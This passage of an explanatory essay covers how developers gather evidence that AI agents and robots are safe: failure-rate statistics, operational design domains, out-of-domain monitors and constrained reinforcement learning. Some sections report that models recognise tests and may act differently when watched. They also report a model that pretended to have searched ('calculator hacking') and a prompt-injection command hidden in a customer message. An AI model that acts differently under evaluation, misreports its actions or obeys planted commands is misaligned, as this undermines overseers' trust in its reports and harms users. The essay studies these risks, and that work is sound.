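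The $15,000 is a pessimistic figure, not a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that 95% upper limits can be counterproductive when used to make decisions, and recommend using everything already known about the likely rate. Suppose that, before testing, the shop considered every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n clean cases, its expected failure rate would be 1/(n + 2), or about 100 in a million, and its expected loss about $5,000. That starting assumption is crude, since hardly anyone would test an agent they expected to fail half the time. The shop should use the pessimistic figure to decide how much money to keep in reserve, and a figure nearer the expected loss to decide whether the agent is worth having.

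### When the calculation fails

The rule of three assumes that real cases resemble the test cases, that the cases are independent and that the system stays the same. An agent can break all of these assumptions.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. They divide the case for trusting a system into a claim, the evidence, and an argument for why evidence from tests supports a claim about real use. They consider the argument the weak part. An agent may choose its own sources and tools as it works, so the configuration in use can differ from the one that passed the tests.

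Testers can easily miss that their cases are not independent. Suppose the shop made its 10,000 cases by writing 100 templates and changing the names and prices in each. If all the variants of a template succeed or fail together, the shop has run only 100 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 3%, which means up to 30,000 failures in a million cases and a loss of up to $1.5 million. Failures in the field also cluster, because customers tell each other what works. Within a single case, each of the agent's outputs becomes part of the next input, so one early misreading can spoil every later step.

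Change is a particular problem for agents with memory because, as Richard and colleagues point out, such an agent is not the same test subject from one week to the next, even without an announced update. The service agent that collapsed after one well-rated refund would have passed any test its operators gave it in the early rounds. If the shop wipes the memory after each conversation, every customer meets the agent in the state that the shop tested.

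### Why a narrower environment needs less evidence

Good performance in one kind of case may not carry over to another, so a careful developer wants evidence for each. The rule of three can also be applied to each kind separately. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety, notes that the rule applies to subgroups, such as patients of one sex or age group. The calculation then uses only the number of people studied in that group.

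Suppose the refund agent works in four languages, on five types of product and through three channels (web chat, email and telephone). That makes 60 combinations. If the shop spreads 10,000 clean cases evenly, each combination gets about 167, and the upper limit on its failure rate is 1.8%. To show a failure rate below 3 in 10,000 in every combination, the shop would need 600,000 clean cases. If it restricts the agent to English, web chat and two types of product, two combinations remain, and 20,000 clean cases are enough.

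This saving depends on the combinations being different enough to need separate evidence. If the agent handles toasters and kettles in the same way, the shop can reasonably pool the evidence for both. Narrowing also doesn't reduce the evidence needed for any one condition. A car that drives only on dry motorways still needs to cover 275 million miles without a death to show a death rate below 1.09 per 100 million miles there, but its developer doesn't have to repeat the test for snow.

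Richard and colleagues similarly conclude that testing to date does not support broad claims about how a whole agent system will behave. They add that, as methods mature, testing could support narrower claims, such as those about a bounded mission or about rules that software enforces while the system runs.

### Predicting behaviour in a setting nobody has observed

If developers could work out what an agent is trying to do, they might not need to test it in every setting. The Google DeepMind paper *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, ICML 2025) shows mathematically the limits of this approach.

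The assumptions favour the person making the prediction. The agent acts on a world model, an internal account of what causes what. Its model correctly predicts the effects of every available decision in the setting where people have observed the agent, a property called grounding. The agent always picks the decision that is best according to its model. This person can see the agent's circumstances, its decisions and how well they turned out, but not the model.

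Bellot and colleagues illustrate the problem using a medical agent that chooses between two treatments. The agent has learned exactly how well each works for patients with different blood pressures. The hospital now wants to use it for people on a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. The patients who naturally had that value may have differed from the others in ways nobody recorded, such as fitness, so their results don't show what the agent expects for everyone else. Two world models can both fit all the observed data but lead to opposite treatments for the new patients.

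The main theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision. In a simple case, let q be the share of observed patients who already had the fixed blood pressure, and let a and b be the average results of treatments A and B among them, on a scale from 0 to 1. Assume that neither treatment affects blood pressure and that the agent knows nothing else about the patient. The agent's expected result for A must be at least aq, which would mean that A fails completely for everybody else. Its expected result for B can be at most bq + (1 − q), which would mean that B works perfectly for everybody else. The observer can therefore rule out B only if

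aq > bq + (1 − q), or a − b > (1 − q)/q

In the paper's example, q is 0.4, so the right-hand side is 1.5. Since a − b can't be more than 1, the observer can't rule out either treatment, whatever the results. If q were 0.9, a difference of just over 0.11 would be enough to rule one out. Observing the agent in more settings can tighten these limits. If the observer knows only that something has changed in the new setting, the observed behaviour doesn't rule anything out.

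Real agents may have muddled world models and may not choose what those models rate best. Allowing for such errors generally widens the range of behaviour an observer has to expect. But the theorem concerns only what an observer can prove from behaviour, and knowledge of the agent's internals, or of cause and effect in its environment, can narrow the range. A decision that nobody can rule out may also be unlikely.

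The same problem could arise with the refund agent. Suppose some customers in testing attached photographs of the damage, and the agent usually paid them. It may have taken the photograph as proof, or it may have learned that people who bother to send one are usually honest. If the shop then starts requiring a photograph from everybody, the two explanations predict different decisions. The shop can test the agent again under the new rule, or have a person handle those cases until it has done so. The $50 cap still applies in the meantime.

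### Models that recognise tests

Testing also differs from use because language models can often tell which of the two they are in. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked them which were which. Each model's score was based on how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

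The gap can be much wider with a developer's own data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own conversations as tests or real use. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real use. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py.

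These experiments asked the models directly. A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so the scores are closer to an upper limit on awareness in ordinary testing than to a measure of it. Developers also count how often models mention tests in their written reasoning, but that count can understate awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, yet the share of tests in which the model raised the possibility without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, compares such mentions in safety tests and in real traffic, and acknowledges that their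 absence does not show that a model is unaware.

Reading the network's internal activity might avoid this problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could use that activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models it covers. But a difference between two sets of prompts doesn't show that a model recognised a particular prompt as a test. To check for recognition, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a § sign in its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without mentioning it in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried could reliably predict the sign from the model's internal activity, although they considered this an easy case.

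It is less settled whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that adjusting the internal activity associated with test awareness changed how safely open-source models behaved, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, a note saying that the prompt was a test greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models. This shows that models can behave better when told they are being tested, but not how often they notice a test and adjust unprompted. Donnelly and colleagues cite work by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers.

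This evidence seriously weakens artificial-looking tests of how a model chooses to behave, such as whether it deceives users or cheats. In the worst case, 10,000 clean results would show only how the agent behaves in tests, and the shop would have no evidence about how it would treat real customers. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is, as Li and colleagues point out, if it misbehaves because it thinks a simulation has no consequences. Ordinary errors are less of a worry, because an agent that misreads delivery dates will probably misread them in a test too, unless it makes more effort when it thinks someone is checking.

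### What simulation and scenario tests add

Most miles a car drives are uneventful, so driving more miles is an inefficient way to look for rare failures. Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing it with simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies.

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van once in every million miles, and the car fails to stop one time in a thousand, which makes one failure per billion miles. To show a rate that low, a developer would need 3 billion miles on the road without such a failure, but only 3,000 runs of the scenario in a simulator without one. The simulator runs can replace the road miles only if the developer knows how often the scenario occurs, has an accurate simulator and has thought of the scenario in the first place.

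Testers can draw scenarios for software agents from written rules. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank. Running in shadow mode, alongside the bank's normal process, the agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. Simulated tests then exposed the cause, a faulty rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names.

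Their method generates at least two scenarios from each regulation, one where the agent should apply it and one where it should catch a violation, and adds cases on either side of any numerical threshold. In a pilot across four industries, these scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements on average, against 33.1% for scenarios built around imagined types of customer. The advantage over asking a language model for scenarios was not statistically reliable. Even the better method missed about half of the requirements, although they were already written down.

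Williams and colleagues test a new model on real conversations with an earlier model instead of invented scenarios. They remove the earlier model's last reply and have the new model write its own. Because the conversations come from real users, they contain few signs of a test. Three measures of test recognition in simulated use stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use.

Their forecasts of how often a model would misbehave were usually within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They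 attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real systems, which better engineering could reduce.

Testing is still unlikely to find very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million, which is consistent with the rule of three. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but they say this may still miss dangers created by abilities that earlier models lacked.

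Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because an unreleased agent given live tools could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses, giving it access to the original records and a copy of the relevant code. A model trying to tell the simulated runs from real ones did little better than chance. The shop could replay old complaints against a copy of its order database, with a payment tool that moves no money.

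The method also needs records from an earlier release. A shop launching its first refund agent has only records of conversations with human staff, and customers may write differently, or try different tricks, when they know a machine will answer.

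## Defining the permitted environment and noticing when the system leaves it

A developer who wants to rely on test results has to write down the conditions the tests covered, keep the system within those conditions and notice when it leaves them. Robbins's envelopes require much the same knowledge, but the car industry has gone further by producing standards with units of measurement.

### The operational design domain

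Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces the standard's definition of this domain as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These can include weather, geography, time of day, and kinds of traffic or road that must be present or absent.

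Each feature has its own domain. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), a joint edition of J3016 by SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives the examples of one feature that drives in heavy motorway traffic and another that drives anywhere inside a marked city centre. A car could have both, and evidence about one would be of little use in judging the other.

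ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), better known as ISO 34503, lists the attributes from which developers build a domain. It sorts them into three groups:

- Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as zones, road types, junctions, signs and surfaces.
- Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and network connections.
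- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

Every attribute needs an objective measurement. If a system can handle only light rain, its developer should write "below 2.5 mm per hour". Attributes can depend on each other. In one of ISO's examples, the top speed is 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. A limit can include a duration, such as no more than two minutes of heavy rain.

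ISO distinguishes this design domain from the target domain, which is the conditions where the system will work, and from the current domain, which is the conditions around it now. Before launch, a developer can compare the design domain with the target domain to see how often the system will have to stop. While running, the system has to compare the design domain with the current domain to know when to stop.

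### A specimen for a delivery robot

Domains vary greatly with the job. ASAM, a standards body that is developing a common format for them, contrasts a low-speed shuttle on fixed urban routes, among pedestrians and cyclists, with a motorway system that drives only on dry, divided four-lane roads. A robot that carries groceries along pavements is closer to the shuttle. A short domain for an imaginary one might look like this:

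| Group | Attribute | Permitted conditions | How the robot checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenery | Zone | Mapped pavements within 2 km of the shop, except by the school from 8 to 9 am and 3 to 4 pm | Satellite position, map and clock |
| Scenery | Surface | Paved, slopes up to 8%, kerbs up to 3 cm | Map and tilt sensor |
| Environment | Weather | Rain below 2.5 mm per hour, above 3°C, no snow | Rain gauge, thermometer and cameras |
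| Environment | Light | Daylight or working street lamps | Light sensor |
| Environment | Connection | Delay to the remote operator below 0.3 seconds | Test signal every second |
| Dynamic | People | At most ten within 5 metres | Cameras |
| Dynamic | Own speed | 6 km/h when dry, 4 km/h in rain | Wheel sensors |

If any line fails, the robot pulls over where the pavement is wide, stops and calls its operator.

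The exception for the school matters because, under ISO's rules, a named zone includes everything inside it that the developer has not explicitly excluded. The line about people is the weakest. A thermometer can easily distinguish summer from winter, but counting a crowd takes a trained network, which may fail in fog or low sun. The robot would then have to use its cameras to detect that they were no longer reliable.

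### From the domain to a claim of coverage

A domain describes where the robot may work but not what will happen there. To make a test scenario, a tester picks conditions from the domain, adds what other people do and states how the robot should respond. Suppose the robot has to cross a side road in light rain as a cyclist approaches. The tester first gives each condition a range, such as 10 to 30 km/h for the cyclist's speed and 0 to 2.5 mm per hour for the rain. The tester then picks exact values, such as 22 km/h and 1.4 mm per hour, so that a simulator can run the scenario.

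Some test scenarios should be on or outside the boundary of the domain. For instance, ISO wants testers to confirm that a system does not start where it isn't permitted to work. Our robot should stay in the shop if the gauge reads 3 mm.

Showing that the scenarios cover the domain is much harder. If a domain has ten attributes and the tester divides each into four ranges, there are 4^10 combinations, or just over a million. A common shortcut is to cover every pair of ranges. There are 720 pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can include them all. But 30 tests can include at most 3,600 of the 7,680 possible triples, so they would miss most faults that need three conditions at once, such as a wet slope in low sun.

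*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) cites a study by Amersbach and Winner that found a persistent gap between the number of scenarios statistically required and the number feasible to compute. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports the criticism that the usual methods of choosing parameters provide no systematic way to tell whether coverage is meaningful. What a developer's claim of 100% coverage means therefore depends on what they counted.

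### Adding probabilities to the checklist

A test can cover every condition in the permitted environment and still give the wrong accuracy, because coverage doesn't account for how often each condition occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the program's accuracy there would be 90.7%.

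If w_i is the share of use that falls in condition i and f_i is the failure rate there, the overall failure rate is the sum of w_i × f_i. If the delivery robot blocks somebody's way on 0.1% of dry trips and 1% of rainy ones, its overall rate is 0.19% in a town where it rains on 10% of trips and 0.46% in a town where it rains on 40%. The robot stays inside its written domain in both towns, so a checklist would show no difference between them.

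The probability of every combination of conditions is hard to find, so Wiesbrock asks the modeller only for the frequency of each condition by itself and for functions that describe how conditions depend on each other, such as snow on temperature. Algorithms then complete the model. Testers can use it to draw cases in realistic proportions, to work out how many cases they need for a given level of confidence, and to reweight old results for a new place. In theory, they should keep dividing conditions until the failure rate is the same throughout each one. Wiesbrock concedes that this is hardly possible in practice and recommends making the model as fine as possible.

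He demonstrates the modelling for automatic trains. His evidence that it improves testing comes from an earlier experiment on a simple example, in which even rough probabilities did better than combinatorial selection. The approach is also better for testing average performance than for finding rare disasters. A realistic sample will seldom include those, so the developer still needs the checklist for them.

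### Domains for general AI systems

Conditions such as rain and road type cannot define the permitted environment of a system that works with text. Khlaaf (2023) proposed an operational design domain for AI in general in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. She argues that the risks of general-purpose models have been intractable to assess because nobody has defined where the models will operate. She points out that aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design rather than certifying vehicles in general.

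Her domain has five categories, which are easy to fill in for the refund agent. The application is commerce. The users and other people involved include customers, staff and anyone whose data the model learned from. The vectors, or routes by which harm can arise, include the chat window and the order database. Protected characteristics include language and disability, and assets include money and customer records. Going through the list would at least draw attention to the customers whom the shop's English-only rule excludes.

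These categories are a good guide to what might go wrong, but they work less well as a boundary, because no monitor can measure "assets" and stop the agent when they exceed a limit. Khlaaf rates each hazard by multiplying its severity by its probability, but leaves estimating the probabilities to future work. Her paper is a position paper and includes no trial.

Tuan and Sanyal, who tested scenarios for bank and insurance agents, define the permitted environment in a form closer to a specification that software can check. Their "agent operational envelope" has five parts: the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, properties that must always hold, the regulations that apply, and its level of autonomy. For example, an agent that screens for money laundering may flag a transaction, file a report or escalate a case, but may not approve a loan. It must never tell a customer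 that it has filed a report about them. It acts alone within these limits and escalates when unsure. A run complies only if every step satisfies the conditions.

Ordinary tool permissions can enforce the list of actions. The other parts are harder to enforce, because a person or a program has to judge whether a sentence reveals that a report exists. Tuan and Sanyal use another language model as the judge in their tests.

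They also propose a certificate, tied to one version of the agent, that approves it for release if it passes 95% of its scenarios. An agent that passes between 80% and 95% needs a person's approval. They describe these thresholds as illustrative, which is fortunate because the pass rate counts every failure equally. An agent could fail one scenario in twenty and still qualify, whether it made a clumsy calculation or missed a terrorist.

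The paper reports data only on generating scenarios. The certificate requires scenarios for 95% of the regulatory requirements, but scenarios drawn from written rules covered only about half that share in the pilot. Tuan and Sanyal also planted 25 faults in agents. When one model wrote the tests, running the rule-based scenarios exposed 40% of the faults, compared with 48% for scenarios from a plain prompt. The study found no significant difference in fault detection between methods, so better coverage of the rules did not lead to finding more faults. No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass mark, and the gate that would block uncertified agents exists only as a design. Tuan founded the company developing the platform, though the paper reports the unfavourable results in full.

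In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that a single check can't be enough, because the facts needed to judge an action become available at different times. They imagine a care robot that has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 3 pm, offer water and leave residents undisturbed during rest periods.

A first layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's rules before the robot has sensed anything. It would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. A second layer compares the state of the building with the permitted domain. If Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, this layer removes that visit from the plan, and if a corridor is dim, it lowers the speed limit there. It can also reduce the robot's autonomy or shorten the time before its next check-in. A third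 layer monitors the robot's movement and makes it wait when a resident steps into the corridor.

What each layer guarantees is what the next one assumes. If the layers keep their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then the chance that all three hold is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each of the three layers succeeds with probability 0.99, the probability that all three succeed is at least 0.97. This bound holds even if the layers tend to fail together. If all three failed on exactly the same 1% of tasks, the true probability would be 0.99, which is higher than the bound.

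The three layers' failure rates are hard to establish. To guarantee no more than one failure in 10,000 tasks, each layer could fail at most once in 30,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take 90,000 independent trials per layer without a failure, and an agent's steps are not independent. Bensalem and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with changing environments and agents that receive messages from other agents. They have published an argument and a sketch with illustrative numbers, but have not tested a working system.

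### Measuring how far the system has strayed

Under guidance from the University of York, developers of autonomous vehicles should show that the vehicle is safe in its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Detection is easy for attributes that a good sensor can measure. The robot compares its position with the map and its rain gauge reading with the limit of 2.5.

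To detect situations that nobody listed in advance, a monitor has to measure how much current conditions differ from known ones. This measurement does not establish whether the system is inside its permitted domain, because a man in a carnival costume may be unfamiliar even on a permitted pavement, and a street outside the delivery zone may look just like the training pictures. A careful developer would therefore check both the listed attributes and how unfamiliar the sensor data is.

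Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) build the operating domain from records in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. Experts usually define a domain before the system exists, and they find it hard to foresee how conditions interact. If a robot's records include steep dry pavements and flat wet ones, separate ranges for slope and wetness would also permit steep wet pavements, where nobody has driven it.

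Their method puts a bell-shaped curve around each recorded condition. The curve has height 1 at the record and falls towards 0 further away. For a new condition x, let α_i(x) be the height of curve i. The combined score is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_n(x))

Suppose a robot has records from winds of 10 and 14 km/h, and each curve has a width of 2 km/h. At 12 km/h, both curves have a height of 0.61, and the score is 0.85. At 20 km/h, the score is about 0.01. If a condition that the developer knows to be unsafe scores too high, the method narrows the curves responsible until the score is low enough.

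The monitor treats x as inside the domain when the score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer decides what share of acceptable conditions the monitor may wrongly reject, say 5%, and scores acceptable records that they did not use to build the curves. With 999 of these records, the threshold is the 50th lowest score. A new acceptable record from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold.

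This puts a reliable limit on false alarms as long as conditions don't drift, but not on missed exits. Christensen and colleagues can guarantee that the monitor rejects every unsafe condition on record, but nobody can count the unsafe conditions that haven't been recorded. They tested the method on synthetic benchmarks and one aviation problem. They avoided neural networks as detectors because a trained detector would need its own safety evidence and operational design domain.

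Fang and colleagues showed in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that some of this difficulty is unavoidable. They proved that, in general, no algorithm trained only on familiar examples can be relied on to reject unfamiliar ones about as well as the best available detector, whatever the unfamiliar ones turn out to be. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar examples can look the same. A shallow puddle and a deep one can produce the same picture, and a detector given only the picture has to accept both or reject both. Even without such overlap, the problem can remain unsolvable, because the familiar examples don't show where the unfamiliar ones will appear.

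However, Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, for instance when there are finitely many possible inputs, no overlap and a rich enough choice of detectors. A developer can move closer to those conditions by narrowing the domain or adding a sensor. A depth probe would distinguish the two puddles, but a better network given the same picture would not. Claims to detect anything unusual deserve suspicion, but a system may well be able to detect a specific hazard, such as ice, from temperature and tyre slip.

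### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one trip in 1,000 leaves the domain, and the monitor catches 95% of these exits and raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary trips. These sound like good figures. Over 100,000 trips, they work out as follows:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trip leaves the domain | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Trip stays inside | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

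Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are right, or 1.9%. Ordinary trips outnumber exits by so much that false alarms on even a small share of them far outnumber the correct alarms, even though the monitor isn't especially bad. A monitor that never raised an alarm would do better on the crude measure of the share of trips classified correctly, at 99.9% against 95%.

Improving the catch rate hardly helps, because even if the monitor caught every exit, only about 2% of its alarms would be right. For half of them to be right, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly one trip in 1,050. Researchers often compare detectors at the setting that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, which gives the same 5% false-alarm rate as this example. A good result at that setting may be of little use to a fleet that rarely leaves its domain.

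More frequent checks make a false alarm more likely during a trip. A monitor that checks once a second makes 1,200 checks in 20 minutes. If the checks were independent, limiting false alarms to 5% of trips would require a false-alarm rate of no more than about one in 23,000 checks. Neighbouring checks are closely related, so the actual requirement is less strict, but the false-alarm rate per picture still can't be used as the rate per trip.

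With 1,000 trips a day, the robot company would get about 51 alarms. If an operator needs three minutes for each, that is about two and a half hours of work, which the company may well consider acceptable. But an operator who sees some 50 false alarms for every real exit may learn to press "continue" without checking. Richard and colleagues describe a similar problem with military staff who approve a system's recommendations. Approval rates rise when the system becomes more reliable, but also when approving becomes a habit. They advise recording how often people reject a recommendation, and why.

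A second monitor can filter the alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, counting only the alarms that both raised would leave 90 true alarms and about 250 false ones, so roughly a quarter would be right. Together the monitors would miss about ten exits instead of five. Two networks that use the same dirty camera will tend to make the same mistakes, so a different kind of sensor is a better choice for the second monitor.

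### What the safe fallback does

Under J3016, the response to leaving the domain depends on the level of automation. A level 3 system prompts a person to take over and has to keep driving for at least several seconds while they do. A level 4 system must be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself, which J3016 defines as a stable, stopped state. The vehicle might stop in its lane, move out of traffic before stopping, or return to the depot. ISO also allows a degraded mode, in which the vehicle keeps driving with reduced performance.

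Driving and falling back are separate abilities, so a car that follows a motorway well may still be unable to find the hard shoulder. A fallback that begins at the boundary of the domain takes place partly outside it, in conditions that the system's ordinary behaviour was not designed for. J3016 permits this temporarily. The developer therefore has to test the fallback in worse weather than the robot may normally work in, or make it start early enough to finish inside the domain. If our robot can take four minutes to reach a wide pavement, starting early requires four minutes' warning of heavy rain.

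Stopping isn't always the safest choice. If a robot is halfway over a crossing, its fallback should be to clear the road before stopping. Similarly, if the refund agent hands over a conversation after paying the customer but before recording the payment, an employee may pay again, so its fallback should finish or undo any such step first. Handing over also works only when someone is free to help. A power cut or a network fault can push every robot in a town out of its domain at once, and one operator can't attend to them all.

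### Where specification breaks down

ISO accepts that no practical definition will cover everything a vehicle may meet. Suppose workmen leave a hole in a permitted pavement without a barrier. The weather is fine, nobody is near, and the map shows a smooth surface, so every condition in the robot's domain is met. An unfamiliarity detector might flag the hole. The developer could also exclude everything the domain does not mention, but the robot would then stop for every unlisted object, such as a pushchair or a pot plant. It seems better to accept that some attributes are missing and to keep the robot slow and light, so that less harm results when it fails to recognise something.

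Adversaries cause a different problem because they look for inputs that satisfy the written conditions. A message to the refund agent may come from a logged-in customer, in good English, about a kettle bought last week, and still contain a hidden command. Richard and colleagues note that text an agent retrieves can act as both data and an instruction, so checking its format or range doesn't establish that it is safe. Any estimate of how often an attack occurs also goes out of date once the attack works, because adversaries will repeat a trick that earns refunds. The frequency of rain, by contrast, doesn't depend on how well a robot handles it.

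Some environments are too open to define usefully with a list of conditions. Richard and colleagues consider applying the driving approach to military command and find that it transfers poorly. Weather, road types and speeds are fairly easy to state in advance, but on a battlefield the enemy is trying to change the conditions. In one of their scenarios, an agent proposes to move a maintenance unit and, separately, to move the unit that is screening the main force, an hour before that force is committed. Both proposals reassign one unit, so a tester might put them in the same class and sample only one. However, the second would leave the force exposed at its most vulnerable moment.

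Agents can also change their own domain as they work. In another scenario, a surveillance system chooses which ships and sensors to query based on gaps it detects in its information, so the tester can't hold the system's inputs fixed. In a third, an ally connects its own system to a shared network, which immediately makes the certified list of connections out of date. Richard and colleagues hope that methods like Tuan and Sanyal's can be adapted to test such agents in a bounded role, such as advising or planning.

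An agent that browses the web has the same difficulty, since each page it reads helps to determine the next. Its developer can set a definite domain by allowing only named sites, but the agent then cannot reach most of what it might have found. If the developer leaves the web open, the written domain can do little to prevent harm, and most protection has to come from limits on what the agent can do with what it reads.

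## Limiting the actions of robots and reinforcement learners

Engineers have developed the most exact limits on actions for robots and reinforcement learners, which are agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Several of these limits come with mathematical guarantees, but every guarantee depends on knowing something about the world beforehand.

### Why a learner tries harmful actions

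A reinforcement learner starts with no information about which actions earn rewards. It tries some, receives rewards and gradually forms a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. If it always took the action that had earned the most reward so far, it might never find a better one, so it has to explore by sometimes taking actions that look worse. A common method is to pick a random action a small fraction of the time.

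Suppose the delivery robot learned on a real pavement, choosing one of five moves every second and picking at random 5% of the time. If one move leads towards the road, the robot would make it at random on 1% of steps, or about 12 times in a 20-minute trip. It would learn that the road is dangerous only from its experiences there.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues described the problem of safe exploration, which is how an agent can try out actions without causing serious harm. A bad experiment in a video game loses some points, but a robot helicopter may fly into the ground. They warned that more sophisticated exploration could be worse than random moves, because an agent that follows a bad plan consistently can get further with it. They also thought that a little prior knowledge would often be enough to avoid the danger, as when someone who wants to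 learn about tigers knows to buy a book about them rather than a tiger.

Penalising harm does not guarantee that an agent will avoid it, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 100 points, and a short cut earns two extra points but causes a collision 1% of the time. The average penalty for the short cut is only one point, so the agent takes it. The agent also has to collide a few times to learn about the penalty.

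Developers can let the agent make most of its mistakes in a simulator. Amodei and colleagues recommended this, but expected that some real-world exploration would always be necessary, because simulators leave things out.

### A limit on average cost

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a learner's world. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for unwanted events, which the learner records separately from the reward. The aim is to find a policy that will

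maximise E[Σ γᵗ r_t] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ d

Here r_t and c_t are the reward and cost at step t, E is the average over many runs, and d is the limit. The number γ is slightly below 1 and gives later steps less weight.

The developer has to define the cost and choose the limit, but doesn't need a model of the world. If training succeeds, the average cost stays within the limit d. Suppose the cost is damage in dollars and the limit is $1 per trip, ignoring γ. A robot meets this limit if it does $1 of damage to a wall on every trip, but also if it makes 99,999 trips without damage and does $100,000 of damage on the next. In general, the limit allows a disaster of cost C with probability up to d/C. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about industrial plants, where such a limit does not rule out any single instance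 of overheating.

Limiting the average makes sense for battery use or wear. For disasters, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that the limit should be zero. Because the penalty for a violation can't be negative, an average of zero rules out even rare violations.

Getting a learner to reach zero cost is difficult. Widely used Lagrangian methods subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward, raising the multiple while the cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below. When the limit is zero, the cost can't be below it, so the multiple can never fall. The agent may behave unsafely if the multiple starts too low, or achieve very little if it starts too high.

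Wagner and colleagues compared their own method, SB-TRPO, with ten others on seven simulated tasks, all with a limit of zero. They trained each method for 20 million steps from each of five random starts. These are some of the results for a car-like robot that had to reach goals among hazards:

| Method | Average reward | Episodes without a violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CUP | 6.1 | 15% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.6 | 45% |
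| SB-TRPO | 2.1 | 66% |
| CPO | −0.89 | 82% |
| C-TRPO | −2.1 | 89% |

The reward in this kind of task mostly measures progress towards the goal, so a robot that stood still would score about zero. The two safest methods scored lower than that and still broke the rules in more than one episode in ten. Results were much better on an easier task, where a hopping robot only had to stay under a speed limit: CPO had no violations, and SB-TRPO and C-TRPO had almost none.

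These figures describe the policies after training. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place where violations do no harm, so their method doesn't address exploration in the real world. They recommend adding other safeguards at deployment.

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) notes that some methods set stricter limits than a cap on an average, such as a cap on the probability of any violation or on the cost at every step. Even these methods only train the learner to stay within the limit. Enforcing it requires a component outside the learned policy.

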